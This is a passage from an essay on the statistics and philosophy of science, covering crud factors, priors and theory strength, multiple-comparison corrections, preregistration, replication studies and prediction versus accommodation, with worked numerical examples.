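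A fixed limit of 0.10 can mislead in both directions. It is a lower bound from one field, so a correlation of 0.15 in another field may not exceed the background there. Applying the limit would also mean discarding a correlation of 0.05 that a good theory had predicted. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, object to any fixed meaning of "small" and "large", and want researchers to judge an effect relative to its context. They still argue that anyone who calls a small effect important has to supply evidence.

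Amy Orben and Daniël Lakens complain that psychologists use the idea of a crud factor loosely. In *Crud (Re)Defined* (2020) they describe it as a convenient tool for dismissing small significant results that a researcher does not like. Orben says in *Travel Grant Report by Amy Orben* that she examined about 200 works and found the term used in many different ways. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* later cites the criticism by Orben and Lakens, but still describes the crud factor as the idea that correlations between 0 and 0.20 are "nothing but noise". Meehl claimed nearly the opposite. Crud becomes easier to detect as the sample grows, while noise shrinks.

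Anyone who dismisses a correlation as crud accepts that it exists, but needs a reason to attribute it to background causes. Researchers can often look for one in the same dataset by checking how strongly the outcome correlates with a dozen variables unrelated to the theory. If those correlations are just as strong, the predicted one is unremarkable. The objection is weak if they are much smaller.

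### What a theory adds to a significant result

Meehl asked what a real difference shows about a theory. Oberauer and Lewandowsky also consider whether the difference is real. A theory affects the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a positive finding is true, through the prior probability of the effect.

Oberauer and Lewandowsky compare two kinds of research, both with 80 percent power and a significance threshold of 0.05. The first starts from a theory that only suggests where to look, such as the theory that bodily movements prime abstract concepts. Most tests of such a theory will find no effect even if the theory is true. They suppose that a tested effect exists with probability 0.1 if the theory is true and 0.02 if it is false. The second kind starts from a theory that implies the effect, and here they suppose that the effect exists with probability 1 if the theory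 is true and 0.2 if it is false. The comparison is fair because in both cases the effect is five times as likely if the theory is true.

| Step | Theory suggests where to look | Theory implies the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the theory is true | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prior probability of the effect | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.06 | 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Effect exists and result is significant | 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
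| Effect is absent and result is significant | 0.05 × 0.94 = 0.047 | 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 |
| Probability that a significant result is true | 0.048 / 0.095 = 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96 |
| Probability of the theory after a significant result | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the theory after a non-significant result | 0.48 | 0.20 |

Researchers can expect about five true findings and five false ones from 100 tests of the first kind, and 48 true findings and two false ones from 100 tests of the second. Both sets of studies might have the same sample sizes, analyses and p-values, so a reader could not tell them apart from the statistics alone. A stricter significance threshold would remove much of the difference in the share of findings that are true. The calculation does not depend on when anyone thought of the hypothesis.

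The last row of the table gives a separate reason to prefer strong theories. A failed test lowers the priming theory's probability only from 0.50 to 0.48, so researchers can run failed tests for years without learning much about whether the theory is wrong. When a theory implies the effect, one failed test lowers its probability to 0.20. Researchers with such a theory also gain more from testing a new prediction than from repeating the first test. After a first success, a successful repeat raises the theory's probability from 0.80 to 0.83, while a successful test of a second prediction raises it to 0.94.

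A theory can also reduce false positives by limiting the researcher's choices. Murayama, Pekrun and Fiedler, in *Research Practices That Can Prevent an Inflation of False-Positive Rates*, argue partly from simulations that explicit theoretical hypotheses formulated beforehand make flexible analysis less harmful. If a theory implies an effect on one outcome in one group, an effect on another outcome in another group no longer counts as a success. This works only if the theory rules out the alternatives. The evolutionary account of arm strength would not have helped much if, as Gelman and Loken believe, it could have fit almost any pattern.

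Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich made a broader version of this case in *A problem in theory* (2019). They argued that psychology lacks general frameworks that connect its separate topics, so researchers take their hypotheses from personal intuition. A framework would also show which new results fit what is already known and which are surprising enough to need more checking. In the table's terms, a surprising result has a low prior. Oberauer and Lewandowsky call the article one of two commendable exceptions to the neglect of theory in debates about replication.

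Meehl's argument does not fully fit this calculation, because Oberauer and Lewandowsky's first column assumes that 94 of every 100 tested effects do not exist, while Meehl held that practically all of them do. Wilson, Harris and Wixted (2020), in *Science is not a signal detection problem*, also reject the division of effects into real and absent ones, and treat effect sizes as continuous. The two arguments can be combined by counting a hypothesis as true only if the effect arises in the way the theory describes. A false positive is then any other significant result in the predicted direction, including one due to crud. If these occur in 32 percent of cases, as in Meehl's example, instead of 5 percent, the 0.51 falls to 0.14 and the 0.96 to 0.79, so the stronger theory still has the advantage. These lower figures apply to correlational studies, whereas the priming studies were experiments.

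### Large samples and false theories

Wilson, Harris and Wixted (2022), in *Theoretical false positive psychology*, distinguish an ordinary false positive, where no effect exists, from a theoretical false positive, where a real effect exists but researchers attribute it to a false theory. Larger samples detect more real effects, including nuisance effects that happen to run in the predicted direction, so they also produce more theoretical false positives.

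An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose researchers test 1,000 theories, each by comparing two groups, and 100 of the theories are true. When a theory is true, the groups differ by 0.5 standard deviations. When it is false, a nuisance effect still makes them differ by 0.1 standard deviations, in the predicted direction half the time. A theory passes if the difference is significant at the 0.05 level and in the predicted direction.

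| People per group | True theories that pass | False theories that pass | Share of passing theories that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 28 | 56% |
| 100 | 94 | 49 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 274 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 450 | 18% |

Going from 20 to 100 people per group helps because studies with 20 per group miss most of the true theories. Beyond a certain size, hardly any true theories are left to find, while false ones continue to pass. Wilson and his co-authors therefore recommend a sample that is neither too small nor too large. The best size depends on how likely the theory is to be true, as David Philip Morgan explains in the Psychonomic Society's *The Goldilocks zone of sample size*.

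They make this recommendation only for research that tests theories. Researchers who want to know how large an effect is should collect as much data as they can. Morgan mentions brain-imaging studies, where samples in the thousands made results more replicable and showed that the associations were smaller than people had thought. These improvements in measurement don't depend on what explains the associations.

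The advice to limit the sample is still odd, because more data cannot make a researcher less informed. With 10,000 people per group, the standard error is about 0.014 standard deviations, which is small enough to distinguish a difference of 0.5 from one of 0.1. The false theories pass only because the test doesn't account for the size of the difference. With 100 people per group, an estimate has to reach about 0.28 standard deviations to be significant, so using the smaller sample implicitly requires the effect to be large. Researchers could state that requirement openly and keep the larger sample.

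To distinguish a predicted effect from nuisance effects by its size, researchers need a theory that predicts at least a rough size. Meehl thought that some theorists could give one if pressed. A theorist might say, for instance, that a correlation below 0.35 would be hard to reconcile with the theory. A large sample would then make the test harder for the theory to pass, as it does in physics. But if the theory predicts an effect no larger than the usual nuisance effects, researchers cannot tell the two apart by size. They then need a more distinctive prediction or an experiment that removes the background causes.

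### How good the theory has to be

The figure of 0.96 depends both on a tight link between theory and prediction and on Oberauer and Lewandowsky's assumption that the theory has an even chance of being true. If a theory firmly implies an effect but has only a 5 percent chance of being true, and the effect has a 2 percent chance of existing if the theory is false, the prior is 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.069. A significant result is then true with probability 0.54, which is hardly better than the 0.51 for a theory that only suggests where to look. If the theory had an even chance of being true and the other assumptions stayed the same, the probability would be 0.94.

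An implausible theory therefore gives a finding almost no protection against being false, even if it predicted the result exactly. Wilson and Wixted suspect that psychology's replication problem may lie mainly with a small percentage of sensational findings (Medical Xpress, 2024). These findings had theories or ideas behind them, but the ideas were unlikely to be true. Citing a theory is thus not enough reason to accept a small effect. Readers also need to ask what supported the theory before this result, and people who work on a theory are likely to rate its chances higher than outsiders do.

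A high prior can also come from sources other than a theory. Previous studies may have found the same effect or closely related ones. A field's record may also show that effects of a certain kind are common, even if nobody can explain them. The best-known examples of small effects found without a specific theory come from genetics. The formula gives the same answer for a prior of 0.6 whichever source it comes from. It therefore supports requiring prior evidence, which a theory is one way to provide.

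Some uses of a finding also don't require an explanation. Meehl exempted what he called technological generalisations, such as whether a particular response to an inkblot predicts suicide. A hospital could use that correlation without knowing its cause, if it held up in new patients. Meehl's argument is strongest against inferring an explanation from a real difference. It gives no reason to doubt that the difference exists, because he assumed that nearly all differences are real.

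A new field also can't wait for strong theories before it collects data. Meehl saw no easy solution for psychologists, and warned that trying to build theories precise enough to predict numbers might be premature. Gelman accepts Meehl's criticism but thinks physics-like theories are the wrong goal for the social sciences, where any strong model is a gross oversimplification. He recommends that researchers build the best model they can, gather data until the model fails, and then improve it, instead of trying to reject a null hypothesis that nobody believed.

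A first significant result deserves little confidence if it came from searching without a strong theory. In Oberauer and Lewandowsky's example, the probability that such an effect is real is only 0.51. One successful repeat of the same study raises it to 0.94, even though the theory behind the effect is no better than before.

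## The view that strict procedure is enough

Some methodologists conclude that small, unpredicted effects don't need a theory behind them, because repeating the study can test whether they are real. They think such an effect deserves belief if the researchers kept their chance of being wrong low and other people can check that they did.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has worked out a detailed version of this view. In *Severe Testing* (2025), she argues that data support a claim only if they agree with it and would probably have agreed with it less well had it been false. She calls the probability of that worse agreement the severity with which the claim has passed its test. Severity measures how thoroughly the test probed the claim for error, not how probable the claim is.

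Mayo's standard example is the temperature of a body of water. Someone takes 100 readings to test whether the mean exceeds 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The readings average 152, with a standard error of 1. If the true mean were 150 or lower, at least about 98 percent of such samples would average less than 152, so the claim that the mean exceeds 150 passes with a severity of 0.98. The same readings support stronger claims less well. The severity is 0.84 for the claim that the mean exceeds 151, 0.5 for 152 and only 0.16 for 153. Mayo wants researchers to report at least one claim that their data fail to support, which would discourage them from mistaking the estimate of a small effect for its true size.

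This calculation doesn't depend on when anyone thought of the claim. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), Mayo recalls trying to find out what had dented her 1976 Camaro. She looked for a car whose tail fin matched the dent, so the dent both suggested the hypothesis and served as the evidence for it. The inference was still good, because a dent of that shape is practically impossible unless that type of fin made it.

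She treats a DNA database search the same way. Suppose the database holds a million people, and the test wrongly matches an innocent person once in a billion comparisons. The chance of any false match in the search is 1 in 1,000, so a match is strong evidence even against someone nobody suspected beforehand. If the test instead erred once in a million comparisons, a search of a million innocent people would produce at least one false match 63 percent of the time.

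Searching therefore does harm only when it makes support for a false claim easy to find. If a researcher compares two groups on 20 independent traits and reports the one difference with a p-value of 0.01, the severity of the test is about 0.82 rather than 0.99, because noise would produce at least one p-value that low in 18 percent of such searches. Small effects noticed after the fact usually resemble this case more than the DNA match, because noise can easily produce a difference of that size.

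### Three corrections for multiple comparisons

Researchers who know how many comparisons they made can restore the error rate by requiring smaller p-values. Suppose they test five differences and obtain p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30. Without a correction, four of the five are significant at the 5 percent level. Three well-known corrections set these limits:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
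|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Findings that pass | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, and only the first p-value meets it. If none of the five effects exists, each test has a 1 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is at most the sum of these chances, 5 percent, even if the tests overlap.

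In Holm's correction, researchers compare the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 5, the next with 0.05 / 4, the next with 0.05 / 3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.012 passes narrowly, but 0.021 is above 0.0167, so the last three findings fail. The limits can loosen because every finding that passed before the first false one must have been real, which leaves fewer tests that could produce a false finding. Like Bonferroni's correction, Holm's keeps the probability of one or more false findings in the whole set, known as the family-wise error rate, to at most 5 percent. Holm never passes fewer findings than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

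Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those that pass. With five tests, researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one at rank i with a limit of 0.05 × i/5. They accept the finding with the largest p-value that is within its limit, along with all findings that have smaller p-values. Here 0.30 is above its limit of 0.05, but 0.035 is below its limit of 0.04, so four findings pass. Over many analyses, the share of accepted findings that are false will average at most 5 percent, provided that the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

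That guarantee covers the accepted findings as a group. The finding at 0.035 passes only because the other p-values were low. Had the other four all been 0.30, its limit would have been 0.01 and it would have failed. A researcher could get a doubtful finding accepted by adding a few effects already known to be real to the list. A few false leads in a hundred are acceptable when choosing candidates for further study, but someone who wants to rely on one particular small difference should ask for Holm's guarantee.

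All three corrections need a count of the comparisons, which flexible analyses rarely provide, and none of them removes the crud factor.

### Whether a strict threshold can overcome a low prior

A correction limits how often false hypotheses pass, but the case for theory rested on the share of hypotheses that were true to begin with. Ioannidis showed how low that share can be with an imagined study that tests 100,000 genetic variants for a link with schizophrenia. About ten are truly linked, each with an odds ratio of about 1.3, meaning that the odds of the disease are about 30 percent higher with the variant. No theory identifies the ten, so the prior probability for any one variant is 1 in 10,000. With a power of 0.6 and the usual significance threshold, the probability that a significant association is true is still only 12 in 10,000.

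The outcome is very different at a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is the Bonferroni limit for a million tests:

| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Real associations detected | 6 | 6 |
| False associations expected | 5,000 | 0.005 |
| Probability that a finding is true | 0.0012 | above 0.999 |

Both columns have the same prior and the same power, so a strict enough threshold can make up for the lack of a theory, even when the effects are small and there are thousands of hypotheses. It can also work when many teams study the same question. If ten teams each ran the study and at least one of them reported a given association, the probability that the association was real would still be 0.995.

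To keep the power at 60 percent under the strict threshold, a study needs 6.6 times as many people, because the true effect has to lie about 5.7 standard errors from zero instead of 2.2. For a variant found on 30 percent of chromosomes, an odds ratio of 1.3 would require about 2,150 patients and as many healthy controls, compared with about 325 of each at the usual threshold. An odds ratio of 1.05 would require about 64,000 of each. Ioannidis wrote that if most genetic effects on complex diseases were below 1.05, the field would be "largely utopian", though geneticists have since assembled samples larger than that. Researchers who adopted the strict threshold without enlarging the study would cut its power to 0.06 percent, and only 55 percent of their rare findings would be true.

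One large study is better than repeated small ones. Suppose six teams each test a variant at the 0.05 level with a power of 0.6, and accept it only if all six get a significant result. An accepted association would have a 0.997 probability of being real, but the teams would accept only 5 percent of real associations. A single analysis of roughly the same amount of data, at the strict threshold, would find 60 percent of them.

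The calculation so far assumes that false findings arise only by chance. Ioannidis also allowed for bias, the proportion of analyses that should not have produced a finding but did anyway. With a bias of 10 percent, his figure of 0.0012 falls to 0.00044. Even under the strict threshold it is only 0.0006, because nearly all the false findings come from bias. For a finding to be more likely true than false, bias would have to affect fewer than about 6 analyses in 100,000.

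Assuming that bias stays the same as the threshold becomes stricter is probably too pessimistic if the bias comes from flexible analysis. A researcher can often move a p-value from 0.2 to 0.04 by excluding a few participants, but hardly anyone could move it to 5 × 10⁻⁸ that way. Systematic errors are a more serious problem. If patients and controls differ in ancestry, for instance, the resulting false associations become more statistically significant as the sample grows. Strict thresholds are an adequate response to the low-prior argument in fields where researchers can standardise all measurement and analysis and obtain large enough samples.

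Taken at face value, Kanazawa's survey supports, with a severity of about 0.97, the claim that the share of daughters is over 2 percentage points higher among attractive parents. Mayo would not accept the claim on this basis. She insists on checking first whether the researchers selected the comparison, and she follows Fisher in treating an isolated small p-value as insufficient. But even someone who found no fault with the analysis would have good reason to doubt the result, because the demographic record suggests a far smaller difference and the severity calculation does not include that record.

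### How physicists count the places they searched

Particle physicists often look for effects without a theory that predicts where they will appear. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the ATLAS and CMS experiments record pairs of photons, and physicists work out the mass of a particle that could have decayed into each pair. A new particle would appear as a bump at one mass, above a smoothly falling background. Because nobody knows that mass, physicists search the whole range, and chance will produce a bump somewhere if the range is long.

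Physicists searching for a new particle report two figures for a bump in their data. The local significance reflects how often the background alone would produce a bump that large at that mass. The global significance reflects how often it would produce one anywhere in the range searched. Physicists can estimate the global figure by simulating many experiments without a new particle and recording the largest bump in each. They express both figures in standard deviations, or sigma, and by convention claim a discovery only at five sigma, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million that the background alone would produce so strong a result.

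In December 2015 ATLAS reported an excess of photon pairs at a mass of about 750 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). Its local significance was 3.6 sigma, meaning that chance alone would produce an excess at least that large at that mass about 1 time in 6,300. Correcting for all the masses searched reduced this to a global significance of 2.0 sigma, or about 1 in 44. A broader bump fitted the data better and had a local significance of 3.9 sigma, but its global significance was 2.3 sigma after correcting for the different widths as well as the masses. CMS found a bump at nearly the same mass, with a local significance of 2.6 sigma and a global significance of at most 1.2 sigma.

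Much of the excitement came from the agreement between the two experiments, which the global figures understate. If ATLAS had already singled out the mass, CMS was in effect testing only that mass, so its local significance is the relevant figure. Combining ATLAS's global figure with CMS's local one gives a chance of roughly 1 in 900, or about three sigma, still well short of five. This calculation also leaves out the many other searches that both experiments ran, any of which might have produced a coincidence.

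Over the following months, theorists wrote some 500 papers about the excess, with proposals that included heavier relatives of the Higgs boson and composite particles. By August 2016 each experiment had collected about four times as much new data, in which a real 3.6 sigma signal should have reached about 7 sigma. Neither found a significant excess at 750 GeV.

Strict procedure worked here, but correcting the p-value was only part of it. ATLAS's corrected p-value was about 0.02, which would have counted as significant in most psychology journals. The five-sigma convention kept the physicists from announcing a particle, and that convention partly reflects their prior belief that most bumps are false. The 500 papers show how easy it is to explain a result once the data are in.

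### Plans and reviews before the data

Outside physics and genetics, researchers rarely know how many places they searched for an effect. Preregistration is meant to limit the search to the analyses in the plan. Mayo quotes a demanding definition by Lakens and his colleagues, which requires the plan to describe the design, the measures, the data processing and the results that would count for or against each prediction. Drug trials were the first to be preregistered, and the textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* dates the first American requirement to a 1997 law covering trials regulated by the Food and Drug Administration.

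A registered report goes further. Before anyone collects the data, reviewers assess a detailed proposal and the journal commits to publishing the study. This removes the researchers' incentive to find an effect and the journal's opportunity to select significant results.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary articles and 44 percent of the registered reports. The higher figure is implausible as a record of honest testing. Even if every hypothesis had been true, the studies would have needed an average power of 96 percent to produce it, and few psychology studies have that much power.

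The lower figure is roughly what sound testing might produce. If about half of the hypotheses were true, and studies had 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-positive rate, 44 percent of studies would find positive results, and 95 percent of those results would be real. Scheel and her co-authors think that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain the gap. However, they compared existing articles and did not assign researchers to a format, so some of the gap may exist because people choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

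Plans also go wrong once the data arrive. The measurements may be more skewed than expected, for example, so that a different test would be more appropriate. Rubin (2025) objects that a procedure which permits such changes no longer has a known error rate. If the study were repeated many times, the researchers would depart from the plan with some samples and not others, and nobody knows how often or with what effect. This is a milder form of the data-dependent testing described by Gelman and Loken. Rubin concludes that preregistration doesn't help readers judge severity in Mayo's sense if deviations are allowed.

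The objection is correct about the exact error rate, but readers are still better off with a plan, because they can see what the researchers changed and ask for the planned analysis alongside the new one. Hitzig and Stegenga (2020) likewise argue in *The Problem of New Evidence* that a plan can be informative even if the researchers don't follow it strictly.

### The charge that preregistration is redundant

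Aba Szollosi, David Kellen and five colleagues reject the whole approach in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, which first circulated as "Preregistration is redundant, at best". They argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the match between the statistical model and the theory behind it. If a researcher preregisters a random guess and it comes true, nobody should trust the "theory" behind it to make the next prediction. In their view, error rates across many comparisons matter only if researchers choose the comparisons more or less at random, not if a theory dictates them. They also see no reason why writing a plan should lead to a better theory.

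The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers answered critics of preregistration sentence by sentence in *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”* and found ten points of agreement. He accepts, for instance, that preregistration doesn't compensate for a weak theory, and calls it "a crutch for a crutch", since it supports statistics, which in turn support science. But he thinks the critics overlook its main purpose, which is to stop researchers from using the same data to find a hypothesis and to test it. Researchers who explore their data often do this without noticing, and the hypothesis naturally does well on the test.

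Wagenmakers concedes that a strong theory could also prevent researchers from choosing an analysis to suit the result. But he challenges the critics to name a theory in psychology that leaves no room for alternative analyses, and doubts that they can. Astrophysicists have much better theories but still use blinded analysis, in which analysts settle their methods before they can see how each choice affects the result.

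The two sides are partly answering different questions. Szollosi and his colleagues mainly ask whether a result supports an explanation, and a plan does little to establish that. Wagenmakers asks whether the result is real. He has the better argument on that question, especially for small effects that nobody predicted, because there is no theory to determine which comparisons to make.

Hitzig and Stegenga describe a scientist who finds that a drug doesn't prevent heart attacks overall, or in either sex or age group taken alone, but that it appears to work in young men. A second scientist names young men beforehand, tests only them and gets the same figures. They argue that the second result is more convincing, partly because her choice suggests that she knew something about how the drug works. If so, a successful preregistered prediction can be indirect evidence of a good theory, but someone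 who preregistered a lucky guess would get credit for knowledge they don't have.

A preregistered plan also fixes only one of many defensible analyses. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the data behind it. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 34 percent of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect size, and 74 percent led to the same conclusion. Preregistering the original analyses would have removed the suspicion that they were chosen for their results, but the estimates would still have depended on which analysis was chosen. If an effect is only 0.1 standard deviations, a shift of 0.05 is half its size.

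### Fresh data and the replication record

The most direct remedy for an effect found after the fact is to test it on new data. Researchers can't preregister a difference they have already noticed, but they can preregister a second study of it. Because the new data played no part in suggesting the hypothesis, it no longer matters how many analyses the first researcher tried or might have tried.

If new data are hard to get, researchers can explore one half of their sample and test what they find on the other half, but they lose power. A test with an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect in the full sample has only a 51 percent chance of detecting it in half the sample.

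In 2023 a study by John Protzko and colleagues seemed to show that strict procedure works well. Four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects in social and behavioural science, using large samples, preregistration and full disclosure of methods. According to the abstract, which *The preregistration halo* reproduces, 86 percent of attempts to replicate them succeeded, compared with an average of about 50 percent in earlier projects. UC Santa Barbara, where some of the authors worked, published a news item in which the result was called an "existence proof" that researchers could discover new findings and replicate them at a very high rate.

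*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the article in 2024, after Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer criticised it. According to the retraction notice, the authors had misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test, had selected outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind their main claim, although the article said they had. *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), a blog post signed Jessica, is an account by one of the reviewers in the journal's investigation. She found that "original discoveries" sometimes meant the effects in the pilot studies and sometimes those in the later confirmatory studies, and she could locate only a handful of the pilot preregistrations that the article mentioned.

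The retraction removes what looked like good evidence that strict procedure raises the replication rate, though it doesn't show that the 16 effects are false or that preregistration fails. It also shows that readers have little reason to trust a claim of preregistration until someone compares the plan with the article. This paper passed peer review with a mismatch between the two, even though its authors included prominent advocates of preregistration.

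The largest recent test of published findings comes from the SCORE programme, funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Counted by paper, 49 percent of the attempts gave a significant result with the original pattern, 40 percent gave no significant result, and 10 percent gave a significant result with the opposite pattern. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was inevitable because the project selected only positive results. In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which repeated biomedical experiments from Brazilian publications, reported success rates of 15 to 45 percent, depending on the criterion.

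How many of the SCORE papers replicated also depends on the criterion. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the success rate ranged from 29 to 75 percent. The highest rate came from pooling the original data with the new data, which favours the original result because it counts the evidence that led to publication. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect size fell within the replication's margin of error. Published estimates are therefore an even worse guide to how large an effect is than to whether it exists.

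A failure to replicate is also weaker evidence against a small effect than it seems. The SCORE replications had a median power of 99.6 percent, but only to detect an effect as large as the original estimate. A simple study with that much power to detect a correlation of 0.25 needs about 330 people. If the true correlation were 0.10, the same study would fail to detect it more than half the time. Some of the failures probably reflect real effects that are much smaller than first reported, and even strict procedures can't confirm those without far larger samples.

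SCORE can't show whether preregistration helps, because most of its papers date from before the practice became common. The Center for Open Science says that reforms since then might have improved matters. In the same programme, two groups of human forecasters correctly predicted 76 and 78 percent of replication outcomes, whereas none of the three automated methods was consistently effective. The forecasters' accuracy suggests that readers have useful information about a finding beyond its p-value and the procedure that produced it.

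## The view that evidence counts whenever the hypothesis was formed

Forecasters in the SCORE programme could often tell which findings would replicate, so readers can learn something from what a finding claims as well as from the procedure behind it. Some philosophers and statisticians go much further and hold that the support a result gives a hypothesis depends only on the hypothesis, the data and what else people knew, not on whether anyone thought of the hypothesis before the data came in. If they are right, finding a small effect after the fact doesn't make it weaker evidence, though it may be weak for other reasons.

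### Why the order in time might not matter

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell argued that a theory cannot correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill answered in 1843 that such predictions impress only "the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientists should care much about them. Philosophers now commonly say that a hypothesis accommodates a result if someone built it to fit that result, and predicts the result if it fits without having been built to.

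In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that prediction seems to matter because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some reason for it, drawn from earlier knowledge, and that reason adds to the support from the new data. If they were guessing, the hypothesis gains no support from having come first.

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence arrives, can put the same point in a formula:

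odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data if the hypothesis is true / probability of the data if it is false)

The formula has no term for when a hypothesis was formed. The philosopher Colin Howson used a simple case to show that data can support a hypothesis built from them. Suppose an urn holds an unknown mixture of black and white tickets, and 600 of 1,000 random draws are black. Anyone would conclude that about 60 percent of the tickets are black, give or take 3 percentage points. The draws support this hypothesis very well, even though nobody had it before the draws.

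Howson also explained why a theory adjusted to fit a result often deserves less belief than one that implied it. Suppose a rigid theory and a flexible theory each have a probability of 0.5. The rigid theory implies an effect of exactly 4 points. The flexible theory allows ten sizes, all equally likely, and its supporters fill in the 4 once they know the result. The version with the 4 filled in had a probability of only 0.05 beforehand. If the effect is 4 points, the rigid theory's probability rises to 0.91 and the flexible theory's falls to 0.09. The flexible theory's probability would have fallen just as far if its supporters had published all ten possibilities before the study. Gelman and Loken's complaint that an evolutionary account could have fitted almost any pattern of strength and politics therefore doesn't depend on the account having come late.

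The calculation requires a prior probability, which is hard to estimate after seeing the data. Norbert Kerr, the psychologist who coined the term HARKing for "hypothesizing after the results are known", thought that hindsight might make an unbiased estimate impossible. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, replies that scientists have to give public reasons for their estimates, and readers can check those reasons regardless of what the researcher privately felt.

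Rubin imagines a researcher who randomly assigns students to eat either an apple a day for a week or none, measures various outcomes, and finds that the apple eaters are in a better mood. The researcher then searches the literature and finds a theory that vitamin C improves mood, along with evidence that apples contain plenty of it. The researcher presents the hypothesis that apples improve mood as if it had come before the results. Rubin argues that readers can still judge the reasoning about vitamin C on its merits, and then ask how much the result adds to it.

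Readers can judge the reasoning offered for a hypothesis formed after the fact, but they can't see how easy that reasoning was to find. Suppose a researcher finds that people who eat apples are in a better mood, and then finds a theory that explains it. If the apple eaters had slept better instead, the researcher would have looked for a theory about apples and sleep, and quite possibly found one. Readers would have to ask whether the case for mood is any better than the case someone could have made for each of the other outcomes. In fields with many loose theories, it often won't be any better.

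### What a successful prediction might add

Few philosophers now hold that prediction is better in itself. More accept weak predictivism, the view that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable method. Patrick Maher illustrated it with 100 tosses of a coin. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and adds that the last toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's forecast of the last toss far more, although both people endorse the same sequence. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person is much more likely to have some way of knowing the results than to have guessed them.

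The same inference applies, more weakly, to ordinary research. Suppose one researcher in five has a method that produces successful predictions 80 percent of the time, while the others succeed 5 percent of the time by luck. After one successful prediction, the probability that a given researcher has the good method rises from 20 to 80 percent. If the researcher instead fits a hypothesis to known data, the probability stays at 20 percent, because any researcher can do that. The researcher's next prediction therefore has a 65 percent chance of success after a successful prediction, but only 20 percent after a fitted hypothesis.

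Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. The person who wrote them down beforehand then has almost no advantage, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it. Lange concluded that timing itself doesn't matter. An irregular sequence looks like a list of unrelated facts, so getting the first 99 right gives no reason to trust the prediction for the hundredth unless something connects them, and a successful forecast suggests that something does.

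John Worrall, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, denies that it matters whether the evidence or the hypothesis came first. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013) repeats this denial and argues that Maher's account is a less well-formulated version of Worrall's own. Worrall asks whether the data were needed to settle something the theory had left open. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. That pattern supports the claim about the wavelength only if there is already reason to accept the wave theory, and it gives the wave theory itself no support. Astronomers knew long before Copernicus that planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but this still supported his theory, because it follows naturally from the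 idea that observers are on a moving planet.

By Worrall's test, the result of the arm strength study supports the evolutionary theory if the theory implied an interaction with wealth, as Petersen maintains, whether or not anyone had seen the data first. If the data were needed to choose the interaction over an overall effect, as the critics hold, the result supports a particular version of the theory, and only for people who already have other reasons to accept the theory.

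*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) gives the account that applies most directly to small effects. Measurements contain errors, so even a true theory won't fit them perfectly. A theory that fits too closely has probably been shaped to the errors as well as to the real pattern. This is called overfitting, and it makes the theory do worse on new data. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that fitting a hypothesis to known data is defective only when nothing in the method guards against overfitting.

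One safeguard is a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

score = log of the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model − number of adjustable parameters

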